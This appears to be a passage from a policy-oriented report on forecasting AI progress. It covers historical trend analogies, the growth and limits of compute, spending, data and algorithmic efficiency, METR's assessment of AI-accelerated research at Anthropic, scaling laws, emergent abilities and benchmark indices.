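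They compare slowing progress to the discovery of antibiotics. Researchers found new antibiotics rapidly from the 1940s to the 1960s, then slowed as they exhausted what existing methods could easily find. This slowdown would have been harder for a specialist to foresee than the one in aviation, because no known law marked when the easy finds would run out and researchers could not count those that remained.

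Moore's law, the doubling of transistors per chip about every two years, is the analogue for continued progress in AI. Bengio and colleagues say that it held for five decades, which is 25 doublings, or growth by a factor of more than 30 million. Chipmakers hit several limits during that time. Processor clock speeds stopped rising in the mid-2000s because chips were overheating, so manufacturers put several processors on each chip. An analyst tracking clock speed would have seen a plateau even though transistor counts kept growing at the old rate.

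DNA sequencing is a precedent for a trend that accelerates. It improved faster than exponentially between 2000 and 2020 because new sequencing methods replaced the old one. The US National Human Genome Research Institute put the cost of sequencing a human genome at about $95 million in 2001 and under $1,000 in 2020. Until about 2007, the cost fell at roughly the rate of Moore's law. A projection made in 2007 from the previous six years would have been far too pessimistic.

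Hobbs and colleagues picked these analogues to illustrate outcomes they had already described, so the analogues cannot show how likely each pattern is. They do show that in all four fields the method in use was approaching its limits, and that the trend afterwards depended on whether and how soon an affordable successor appeared. Anyone who extrapolates a long trend is partly betting that successors will keep arriving at the rate they did in the past.

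### How often trends jump

Sometimes a new technology is so much better than its predecessor that progress leaps far above the old trend line. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, tried to find out how common such leaps are. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology, including bridges, explosives, ships and chess programs.

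The researchers looked for inventions that might have caused a jump, using their own knowledge, online searches and other people's suggestions. For each one they chose a measure, such as the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day, collected historical data on it and estimated the earlier rate of progress. They measured each jump in years of progress at that rate. Suppose a measure had been rising by 2 a year, stood at 600 five years ago and is now 800. It has made 100 years' worth of progress in 5 years, which the researchers count as a jump of 95 years. They recorded every jump of more than 10 years and called those of more than 100 years large. They called a jump robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the jump to stand out from it.

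Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump of more than 10 years and 15 had at least one of more than 100. Twelve trends (32%) had a jump that was both large and robust, and ten events accounted for all of these jumps. Five of the ten events are listed here.

| Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
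| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy released per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

The researchers treat the 32% as a loose upper bound on the chance that an ordinary trend will jump, because they deliberately picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps. They also followed some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps, which would make the figure too low. The figure covers long periods, in some cases thousands of years, whereas a planner cares about the next three to five years. Large and robust jumps made up only 1.4% of new data points and contributed 14% of all the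 progress in an average trend. The rest came from growth that was less dramatic or less clearly out of line with the past.

Two of the trends concerned AI, and neither contained a 10-year leap. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was performance in image recognition. AlexNet, the neural network that in 2012 persuaded many researchers to take up the methods behind today's AI, did not beat the earlier image recognition trend by 10 years, although the researchers who studied the trend had only two years of competition results to compare it with. An advance can evidently change the direction of a whole field without producing an unusually large gain on the field's benchmark.

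Whether a technology appears to jump ahead of its trend can depend on what is measured and which curve is fitted to past data. The first Atlantic cable took 16 hours to carry a 98-word message, so it was faster than a ship only for messages of up to about 1,400 words. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes were growing exponentially. But British warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and against that curve the *Great Eastern* was 11 to 13 years ahead.

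Some jumps were foreseeable. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains how steady progress can produce a sudden leap when a technology has to cross a threshold before it can affect a record. Early aeroplanes became faster every year, but none had the range to cross the Atlantic, so they had no effect on the record for the fastest crossing. By the time one could fly far enough, in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Ballistic missiles are an even clearer case because they are unpowered for most of their flight, so they can reach another continent only if they start out at an enormous speed. Anyone who had followed the speed of rockets in the early 1950s could have predicted that the first missile with enough range would break the transatlantic record by a huge margin.

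Nuclear weapons and the 1987 superconductor were different, because both depended on new basic science. Chemical explosives had taken about a thousand years to improve from half to twice the strength of TNT, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. For superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, the accepted theory appeared to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. Researchers found a material that reached this limit in 1986 and another that worked above 90 kelvin a year later. The record temperature then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, compared with 0.41 before, so a forecast that included the jump but kept the old growth rate would still have been too low.

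Planners can prepare for foreseeable jumps by tracking the underlying quantities and working out which thresholds are close. This is also a sensible response to the sudden gains that language models have shown on some tasks. Planners can only try to notice unforeseeable jumps early. Sarma and colleagues recommend monitoring that can detect a break in a trend as well as project it forward, and they point out that annual assessments would be too slow if capabilities are changing quickly.

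### Forecasts that change what they forecast

People read forecasts about themselves and react, which can make a forecast come true or stop it from coming true. Social scientists call this reflexivity. Astronomers' forecasts, by contrast, have no effect on when an eclipse happens.

Moore's law is the best-known example of a forecast that helped to fulfil itself. In 1965 Moore first projected that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade, and in 1975 he lengthened the doubling time to two years. By the 1990s the industry was planning around it. The American chipmakers' trade association, and later an international group, published roadmaps that listed how small a chip's features had to be by each target year and which technical problems stood in the way. A company that built machines for printing chips could then spend years on a new model, knowing that the suppliers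 of lenses and chemicals were working to the same date. Moore remarked in 1996 that the law had become more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because every company knew it would fall behind its competitors if it did not keep to the predicted pace.

A target can coordinate effort and attract money, but it cannot remove a physical limit. Progress became slower and more expensive as chip features shrank towards the size of a few dozen atoms, and the international group issued its last roadmap in 2016. Until then, the roadmaps had made the trend steadier than the technology alone would have, so Moore's law is a doubtful precedent for trends that no industry has adopted as a goal.

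Bengio and colleagues report that many AI developers and investors use the past relationship between computing power and performance to guide major investments. Because they expect progress, they help fund the computing power that produces it. This can keep a trend going for years, but it depends on confidence, and a few disappointing models could reduce investment faster than any technical obstacle would.

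A forecast can also fail because people respond to it, an effect called reflexivity. McDonough argues that Marx helped to falsify his own prediction of socialist revolution, because capitalists could read his account of the weaknesses of capitalism and correct them. Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power had a similar effect on a smaller scale, because it prompted Szilard to think about how to prove him wrong. Warnings about dangerous technology are meant to prevent what they predict. If an agency predicts that AI systems will soon find flaws in hospital software, and hospitals repair the flaws in time, the prediction fails because people took it seriously. Forecasters can make such cases less confusing by stating the condition, for example that the attacks will succeed unless hospitals update their systems. Reviewers can then check whether the condition held before counting the forecast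 as a mistake.

### Two errors about electricity

Even when a trend neither stops nor jumps, planners can misjudge the outcome they care about if they misunderstand how the trend leads to it. Energy planners made this mistake in two cases, with errors in opposite directions.

In May 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills argued in *Forbes* that the internet would require much more coal. They estimated that it already used about 8% of American electricity, and thought it reasonable to project that the digital economy would take half the country's supply within a decade. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory checked the estimate piece by piece and found it about eight times too high, which put the true share near 1%. For example, Huber and Mills had assumed that a typical personal computer and its accessories drew 1,000 watts, several times what such equipment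 used. Koomey later estimated that American data centres used about 2% of the country's electricity in 2010.

Huber and Mills were right that internet use would grow enormously. But electricity demand depends on the amount of computing multiplied by the energy used per computation, which was falling fast. Koomey and colleagues later found that the number of computations a machine could perform per unit of energy had doubled about every 1.6 years since the 1940s. At that pace, computing can grow more than seventyfold in a decade without using any more electricity. Huber and Mills had started from an inflated figure, then extrapolated the growth in internet use while neglecting the efficiency gains that largely offset it.

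The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, made the opposite error with solar power. In 2009 the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, and the agency projected 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that figure in 2016, after capacity grew by about 40% a year instead of the roughly 12% the projection implied. In one outlook after another, the agency raised its starting point to match the latest installations but still projected that yearly installations would stay roughly flat or grow only slowly.

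The agency had a partial defence. Its main scenarios were projections that assumed governments would keep to existing or announced policies, though many readers took them for forecasts. Policies did change, notably in China. But the outlooks also gave too little weight to a feedback loop already visible in the data. Subsidies in countries such as Germany had created a market, larger production made panels cheaper, and cheaper panels attracted buyers who needed less subsidy. At the 23% fall per doubling in Lafond and colleagues' data, the tenfold growth that the IEA projected would have cut the price of panels by more than half. That was likely to attract many more buyers than the policies of 2009 had been designed to support.

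Huber and Mills treated a changing ratio as fixed, and the IEA assumed a self-reinforcing driver would soon level off. Planners who project AI capabilities from training compute can make either mistake. They may assume that a given amount of compute will always produce the same capability, although better algorithms keep increasing it. Or they may expect investment to flatten because it has already grown so much, without examining what has funded it.

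## What drives AI progress, and whether it will last

The third premise in the case for planning from trends is that the inputs to AI have grown steadily and will probably keep growing over the planning period of three to five years. Each input therefore only has to keep growing until about 2030.

A driver can be called persistent if it passes four tests. First, it must have a long record, because a growth rate estimated from a few years of data may be largely due to chance. Second, analysts must know what causes the growth, so they can notice when the cause weakens. Third, companies must have already committed money to further growth, for example by ordering chips or building data centres. Fourth, the driver must not hit a binding limit before the planning period ends. In 1960, the speed of passenger aircraft would have passed the first two tests but failed the last.

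### How fast the drivers have grown, and why

Training compute has grown 4 to 5 times a year since 2010, according to *AI in 2030*, a study that Google DeepMind commissioned from the research institute Epoch AI. Bengio and colleagues put the rate for the largest models at 5 times a year. At either rate, compute doubles every five or six months. It has grown mainly because developers have bought more chips and run them in parallel. Longer training runs and faster chips have contributed less, and the computing power that a dollar buys has risen only about 1.3 times a year by Epoch AI's estimate. Most of the growth in compute therefore comes from increased spending, and it can last only as long as companies keep spending more.

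The cost of training a frontier model has grown about 2.5 times a year. Developers can raise this money because investors expect AI to earn it back, and revenue has so far supported that expectation. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculated that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8 times in early 2026. Some of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's growing share of the total. Anthropic was growing about 10 times a year and OpenAI 3 to 4 times, so the combined rate rises with Anthropic's share even if neither company speeds up. Large AI revenues are also only a few years old, so investment has a shorter track record than compute.

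Training datasets have grown about 2.5-fold a year, mainly because developers have collected more of the public internet. Collecting the same text again would not add new data.

Algorithmic efficiency is the hardest driver to measure, because researchers have to infer it from how much less compute a newer model needs for the same result. Bengio and colleagues, citing a 2024 study, say it improves about threefold a year, and that the data are compatible with anything from twofold to sixfold.

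Other estimates have much wider ranges. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms become 6 times more efficient each year, with a range from 1 (no progress) to 50. They combined scores on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. To measure how far extra compute alone moves a model up that scale, they compared larger and smaller Meta models built with the same recipe. They attributed the rest of the improvement to better algorithms. The comparison between Meta's models is the weak point, because only three families had enough data, with four models in each. Extra compute appeared to help much less in the LLaMA 3.1 family than in the two older ones, so more of the progress was attributed to algorithms. The LLaMA 3.1 family implied an efficiency gain of about 20 times a year, and the older families implied 4 or 5.

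*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, ranging from about 1.1 to 3.2 times a year. The lowest comes from researchers who retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations. They could account for a total efficiency gain of 6,930 times between 2012 and 2023. Nearly all of it came from changes that help more as models get bigger, and the rest contributed a factor of only about 2.6. If they are right, algorithms improved quickly partly because compute was growing, and slower growth in compute would also slow algorithmic progress.

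The causes of efficiency gains give better grounds for extrapolating the trend than the measurements do. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the gains to many small improvements that add up, which is the kind of progress that extrapolation handles best. Companies also spend most of their compute budgets on research and development, which funds further gains. Nobody has identified a hard limit that would stop efficiency from improving before 2030. But Tadepalli points out that researchers have used up some of the easiest gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data, so each further improvement may take more work.

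### Multiplying the rates into effective compute

Researchers often combine the drivers into one figure. Effective compute is the amount of compute a developer would need to match today's results using the algorithms of some fixed earlier date. Doubling the number of chips doubles it, and so does an algorithm that needs half as many operations. Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, estimate its growth by multiplying three yearly rates:

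1.5 (compute per dollar) × 2.5 (spending) × 3 (algorithmic efficiency) = 11.25

The formula's result is rounded down to 10 times a year. Training compute is not a separate term in the formula because cheaper computing and higher spending already produce it. Those two factors multiply to 3.75, which is close to the measured growth in training compute. Multiplying the growth of training compute by the growth of spending would count the spending twice.

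Effective compute is the product of compute per dollar, spending and efficiency, so an error in any of these estimates carries over to the total. Suppose that compute per dollar really grows 1.3 to 1.5 times a year, spending 2 to 3 times, and efficiency 2 to 6 times. Effective compute then grows 5.2 times a year if all three are at the low end, and 27 times if all three are at the high end. Over five years, it grows about 3,800 times in the low case and about 14 million times in the high case.

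If the three errors are independent, they are unlikely to all be in the same direction. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the combined error is the square root of the sum of the squared errors. In natural logarithms, half the width of each range is 0.07 for compute per dollar, 0.20 for spending and 0.55 for efficiency. These combine to 0.59, or a factor of 1.8 either way, so effective compute would grow by between about 6.6 and 21 times a year. Because the same misjudged rate applies every year, the error after five years is a factor of about 19 either way.

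Algorithmic efficiency accounts for almost nine-tenths of this variance, so measuring it better would improve the projection far more than better data on chips or spending. But the errors may not be independent. If algorithmic gains depend partly on growing compute, a shortfall in spending would also cause a shortfall in efficiency, and the true range would be wider.

### Epoch AI's argument for extrapolation

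Epoch AI argues that analysts should, by default, forecast each driver from its own trend. They should measure recent growth, investigate its causes and assume it will continue unless there is an obvious obstacle. As evidence, it notes that extending the 2020 trend would have predicted the compute of the largest training run in 2024 with reasonable accuracy. Under this approach, a sceptic who expects growth to stop by 2028 has to identify the limit and show that it will take effect by then.

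The argument is partly circular. Compute will keep growing if investors keep paying for it, investors will keep paying if models improve enough to earn money, and models will improve if compute keeps growing. This loop can last for years, but a failure in any part would spread to the rest. Google DeepMind, which paid for the study, benefits when people expect AI to keep growing. But Epoch AI shows its calculations, so critics can check them against the supply of power, chips, data and capital.

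The power needed for the largest training runs has roughly doubled every year and had passed 100 megawatts when Epoch AI wrote in 2025. On trend it would reach about 10 gigawatts by 2030, which only the largest power plants generate. Bengio and colleagues give a range of 4 to 16 gigawatts. Meta's planned data centre in Louisiana would exceed 2 gigawatts. Developers can spread a training run over several sites, as Google did for Gemini Ultra, and they can add solar panels with batteries or gas turbines that need no grid connection. Epoch AI concedes that runs above a few gigawatts may still prove unmanageable by 2030. But if power stopped at 2.5 gigawatts instead of 10, the largest run would have a quarter of the projected compute, and because compute is growing so fast, that would at first put it only about one year behind the trend.

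The supply of chips becomes a limit a little later. The world's total stock of AI computing power grows about 2.3 times a year, roughly half as fast as the largest training runs. Epoch AI thinks training runs can keep outgrowing the stock for now, because a frontier run in 2025 used only about 2.5% of it while under way. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that a single company owns between 10% and 40% of the world's data centre AI chips. If current trends continue, one run would need 40% of all AI chips, the top of that range, by about 2029 or 2030. After that, training compute could grow only as fast as the chip supply, unless companies pooled their chips or trained for longer. A new chip factory takes three to five years to build, so decisions companies make now will largely determine the supply in 2030.

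If only human-written text counts, data looks like the tightest constraint. Epoch AI estimates that the public stock is between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and that developers could exhaust it before 2027. Images, audio and video might enlarge the stock tenfold, although a frame of video teaches a model less than a paragraph of text. The more promising source is synthetic data, which AI systems generate. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used tens of millions of tokens of human-provided problems to train its R1 model to reason, and the model produced trillions of tokens of its own from them. This works best when a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. Bengio and colleagues warn that where answers are hard to check, as in strategic planning, errors can build up when models learn from other models' output. A shortage of human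 text may therefore have more effect on which abilities improve than on how much compute developers can use.

Epoch AI considers capital the most uncertain constraint. If the trend continues, the cluster of chips that trains the largest model of 2030 would cost about $200 billion, close to 1% of the American economy. A developer can spread that cost over many models and their customers, but it needs the money up front. Current spending plans are consistent with the trend until 2028. To stay on trend after that, AI companies would need revenues of hundreds of billions of dollars a year, which they would reach if revenue kept tripling.

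Efficiency and compute have both grown for a long time, for known reasons, and data has workable substitutes. Of the four drivers, investment is the least likely to last through the planning period, because it depends on what investors believe about the future.

### Two figures for 2030

Bengio and colleagues write that if the trend in training compute continues until 2030, developers could train the largest models with about 3,000 times as much compute as today. But their key findings cite forecasts that supplies of energy, chips and data would allow 125-fold growth by then. These figures seem to conflict, though simple multiplication suggests how they fit together.

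| Yearly growth | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 64 | 1,024 | 16,384 |
| 5 times | 125 | 3,125 | 78,125 |

At 5 times a year, compute grows 125-fold in three years and roughly 3,000-fold in five, so the two figures probably use the same rate over different numbers of years. The lower figure doesn't imply a ceiling, because compute that can grow 125-fold without meeting a hard limit may be able to grow further.

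According to the same report, chip production by 2030 could support a training run with 100,000 times the compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, while the trend requires only 10,000 times. This tenfold margin depends on the growth rate. Growth of 10,000 times over seven years is about 3.7 times a year. At 5 times a year, the total would be about 78,000 times, more than three-quarters of what chip production could support. Small differences in the rate also explain the threefold gap between two projections for 2030. Epoch AI's own projection of 1,000 times corresponds to growth of 4 times a year for five years, while Bengio and colleagues' projection of 3,000 times corresponds to 5 times a year over the same period.

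A cautious planner can use 125 as the growth that the study of constraints supports, and 3,000 as the growth if the recent rate holds for all five years.

### The trend that did not last

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (May 2018) reported that the compute used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000 times. A two-year doubling time would have given growth of only 7 times. In an early version of the argument for planning from trends, the company concluded that, as long as the trend continued, it was worth preparing for systems "far outside today's capabilities".

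A doubling time of 3.4 months means growth of about 11.5 times a year. Chips were improving far too slowly to supply that growth, so spending had to rise nearly as fast. Ryan Carey, an AI safety researcher, argued that the trend would hit physical and financial limits within the decade, as AI Impacts noted at the time.

In a 2022 report also called *AI and Compute*, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated what the trend would cost. At the prices Google then charged for cloud computing, the model that the trend implied for the end of 2021 would have cost about $450 million to train. They projected that if the trend continued, the largest model would cost more than the Apollo programme by late 2024 and more than the annual output of the American economy by 2026, even with computing becoming steadily cheaper. They concluded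 that the trend was unsustainable and that developers would have to rely more on better algorithms.

Growth did slow. Epoch AI estimates that compute has grown 4- to 5-fold a year since 2010, doubling every five to six months. At OpenAI's rate of 11.5-fold a year, compute would have grown by a factor of about 300 million between 2018 and 2026, compared with about 170,000 at 4.5-fold a year. A projection from OpenAI's rate would therefore have been too high by a factor of nearly 2,000.

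The four tests would have exposed the weakness in 2018. The record covered less than six years and ended with AlphaGo Zero, a program for playing the board game Go that used unusually large amounts of compute for its time. The growth came from increases in spending, which had started very low. A company can easily spend ten times more on training when the previous run cost a few thousand dollars, but not when it cost a billion. Anyone who knew the price of compute could calculate when spending would reach its limit, as Lohn and Musser did.

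Their calculation left room for compute to keep growing, and it did, at a rate that companies could afford. OpenAI's advice to prepare for much more capable systems turned out to be sound, even though its doubling time did not last. Forecasters therefore have reason to test a trend's rate separately from its direction.

A frontier training run now costs $500 million. If that cost keeps growing by a factor of 2.5 each year, it will reach about $49 billion in five years and $4.8 trillion in ten, or roughly a sixth of today's American economy. A few very rich companies could pay $49 billion if they expected a return, but nobody could plausibly pay $4.8 trillion. Spending can therefore keep growing at its current rate through the planning period, but its growth must slow well before 2036.

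### Falling share prices and a new rule on chips

Investors began to test the trend in the autumn of 2026, when they sold off shares in AI companies. A lasting fall in share prices would make it harder for developers to raise money, which would threaten investment, the weakest of the four drivers.

Share prices are a poor measure of compute, because companies keep their data centres running when their shares fall. Much of the hardware for the next few years is already on order or under construction. The clusters at risk are those that companies would have to finance next, which would train the models of 2029 and 2030. Developers that depend on outside money are more exposed than those that can pay from the profits of other businesses. Planners will learn more from chip orders and companies' capital spending than from short-term falls in share prices.

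If a loss of confidence kept spending level, cheaper computing and better algorithms would still multiply effective compute by 4.5 each year at Genewein and colleagues' rates. Over three years, effective compute would grow about 90 times, compared with 1,400 times if spending kept growing. This assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate without larger budgets for experiments.

Government policy can interrupt a driver of AI progress more abruptly. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China for years, and in November 2026 it introduced a rule on remote access, which means renting chips in a data centre elsewhere instead of importing them. A developer that loses remote access has to train on the chips it can obtain at home, so its compute may grow more slowly even if it has plenty of money.

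The rule mainly changes who can use the chips, and American developers might find them easier to get, so it barely weakens a projection for the global frontier. It matters more to a government that wants to know when a freely downloadable model will match today's best, because Chinese companies release many of the strongest downloadable models. That government needs a separate projection for Chinese compute, with a lower growth rate and a wider range.

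### AI that speeds up AI research

A driver can also grow faster than its trend. AI systems now write code, run experiments and analyse results for the companies that build them. If this makes research faster, better models arrive sooner and can speed up research again.

METR, the organisation that measures time horizons, investigated how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. Over eleven weeks between August and October 2026, METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot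 Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

The main measurement used an index that puts many benchmarks on a single scale, much as Ho and colleagues did. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests this gap may exist because the scores of earlier Anthropic models are too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

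Progress was already fast during the comparison period. Ho and colleagues had found that frontier models improved almost twice as quickly after April 2024 as before. In simulations, their method could detect a doubling of pace within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations with no acceleration. An apparent doubling of pace in one index therefore needs support from other evidence.

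METR had such evidence but could publish little of it, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and redacted most of what METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions and disclose that material had been redacted, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Outsiders can examine the index, but they have to trust METR's judgement on the rest of the evidence.

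The episode also shows how much a public summary can leave out. In August Anthropic publicly reported that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of the report gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

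Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. On a simple reading, Anthropic's pace without AI assistance would be about 1.2 times its old pace.

Anthropic has reported that, with AI writing code, it produces about eight times as much code as before. This does not translate directly into eight times the progress, because researchers also have to choose experiments, wait for results and interpret them. Thomas Kwa of METR, giving a personal view, started from this kind of bottleneck in examining what the increase in code implies for research. If researchers spend half their time coding and every experiment needs the same mix of coding and other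 work, even instant coding could only double the number of experiments. An eightfold increase in code therefore means that people are working differently or that some of the extra code is worth less.

Tadepalli built an economic model to study when AI progress could keep accelerating through AI's own contribution to research, with the number of chips and human researchers fixed. The model has two conditions. AI must take over a growing share of research tasks fast enough that the tasks left to people don't become a bottleneck. The computing power AI needs per task must also fall fast enough for the fixed stock of chips to cover the growing number of tasks.

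The second condition is less clearly met. Progress can sustain its own acceleration only if the ratio of efficiency growth to research workforce growth is above 1. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows by 0.92 a year in logarithmic terms and the workforce by 0.86, a ratio of 1.07. At that ratio, each doubling of research effort slightly more than doubles efficiency. But the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.45 to 2.52. Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations, a figure that Tadepalli explicitly does not offer as a probability. When efficiency progress was in the slowest fifth of the assumed range, the acceleration never sustained itself, and in the fastest fifth it did so 85% of the time. The model leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments, which may be the main bottleneck.

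AI progress could outpace planners' schedules in the next few years even without a self-sustaining acceleration. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Even if the pace only stays doubled, developers will make as much progress in eighteen months as they would have made in three years at the old rate. If a government used the old trend to schedule a safety measure that takes three years to build, the measure would then be ready eighteen months too late.

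## From more compute to new capabilities

The fourth premise in the case for planning from trends is that capabilities have risen regularly with the drivers. A government that plans from compute figures needs this premise to hold over four steps. More compute must lower a model's prediction error, lower error must raise its benchmark scores, higher scores must mean it can do useful work, and that work must have effects outside the test. The evidence is strong for the first step and weakens with each later one.

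### Compute and prediction error

In pre-training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token in a text. Researchers measure its error by its loss, which is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 3 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 5%, since e⁻³ is roughly 0.05.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power law of training compute. In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor too. Their estimate for compute was

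loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89. The table applies this rule to an imaginary model that starts with a loss of 3.

| Compute | Loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 5.0% |
| 10 | 2.67 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 2.38 | 9.2% |
| 1,000 | 2.12 | 12.0% |

The loss in each row is 11% lower than in the row before, but reaching it takes ten times as much compute. This is why steady progress in AI has required exponential growth in compute.

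Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) revised the law in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, after training more than 400 models of different sizes. For two years, the best-known recommendation had been Kaplan and colleagues' advice to spend most of any extra compute on a larger model. Hoffmann and colleagues still found that performance improved predictably with compute, but they concluded that this advice was wrong and that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable connection strengths), on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and had used about the same compute.

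Hoffmann and colleagues also added a floor of 1.69 to the formula, because no model can predict text perfectly. In their fit, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the loss above the floor. From a starting loss of 3, this version gives 2.14 after a thousandfold increase, almost the same as the 2.12 in the table. After a millionfold increase it gives 1.85, while the version without a floor gives 1.50, which is below the floor. The comparison is only illustrative because the two teams used different text, but it shows the hidden ceiling problem again.

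The laws have forecast well over shorter extrapolations. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Sarma and colleagues count such regularities among the forecasting inputs with predictive value. But the laws cover only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. They don't describe the gains from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful attempts at a task, and these gains are a growing part of recent progress.

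### Sudden abilities and how to score them

People use models for what they can do, and the link from loss to particular abilities has been much harder to establish. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The paper lists dozens of examples, including arithmetic and unscrambling words. Scores stayed near chance over a wide range of compute and then rose sharply.

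In their reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that many of the jumps came from how researchers had scored the answers. Suppose a model has to produce a five-digit number and gets no credit unless every digit is right. If it has an independent chance p of getting each digit right, its expected score is p⁵.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Score on 5-digit answers | Score on 20-digit answers |
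|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | Almost 0 |
| 70% | 17% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |

The underlying skill in the first column improves gradually, but an analyst who looks only at 20-digit answers sees no progress for a long time and then a sudden jump. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on one large collection of tasks appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring methods. When they gave partial credit for arithmetic, the improvement looked smooth.

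This explains many of the jumps but doesn't make them harmless. A bank transfer with one wrong digit still goes to the wrong account, and a program with one wrong instruction may not run, so the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters in such cases. The smooth measure helps a forecaster only if somebody has identified and tracked it before the jump. Some thresholds also remain when the scoring changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found tasks on which models performed at chance until their loss fell below a certain level, even with partial credit.

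OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models with at most a thousandth of its compute, but conceded that some other abilities were still hard to predict. Ho and colleagues note that scores on many benchmarks tend to follow an S-shaped curve as compute grows, and that forecasting is hardest before the steep part begins. Most abilities probably do not appear without any earlier sign, but a planner who sees a model score 2% on a dangerous task learns very little about how far away 60% is.

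### Many benchmarks on one scale

Each benchmark is informative only on the steep part of its curve, so no single benchmark can show a long trend. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, would score zero on today's hard mathematics problems, but so would much better models. Strong models all score close to 100% on the old tests.

The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this by combining benchmarks, using the method that Ho and colleagues developed. They give every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D on the same scale, and assume that

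score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope α is large for a benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known results. The study used 1,324 scores from 179 models. Two models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared through other models tested on both.

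On this scale, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year. Suppose progress continues at that rate, and the best model today scores 50% on a benchmark with an illustrative slope of 3. The best model would have scored 4% two years ago and 16% one year ago, and would score 84% a year from now and 96% in two years. Steady progress therefore produces scores that rise slowly, then quickly, then level off, so neither the rapid rise nor the plateau is evidence that the pace of AI progress has changed.

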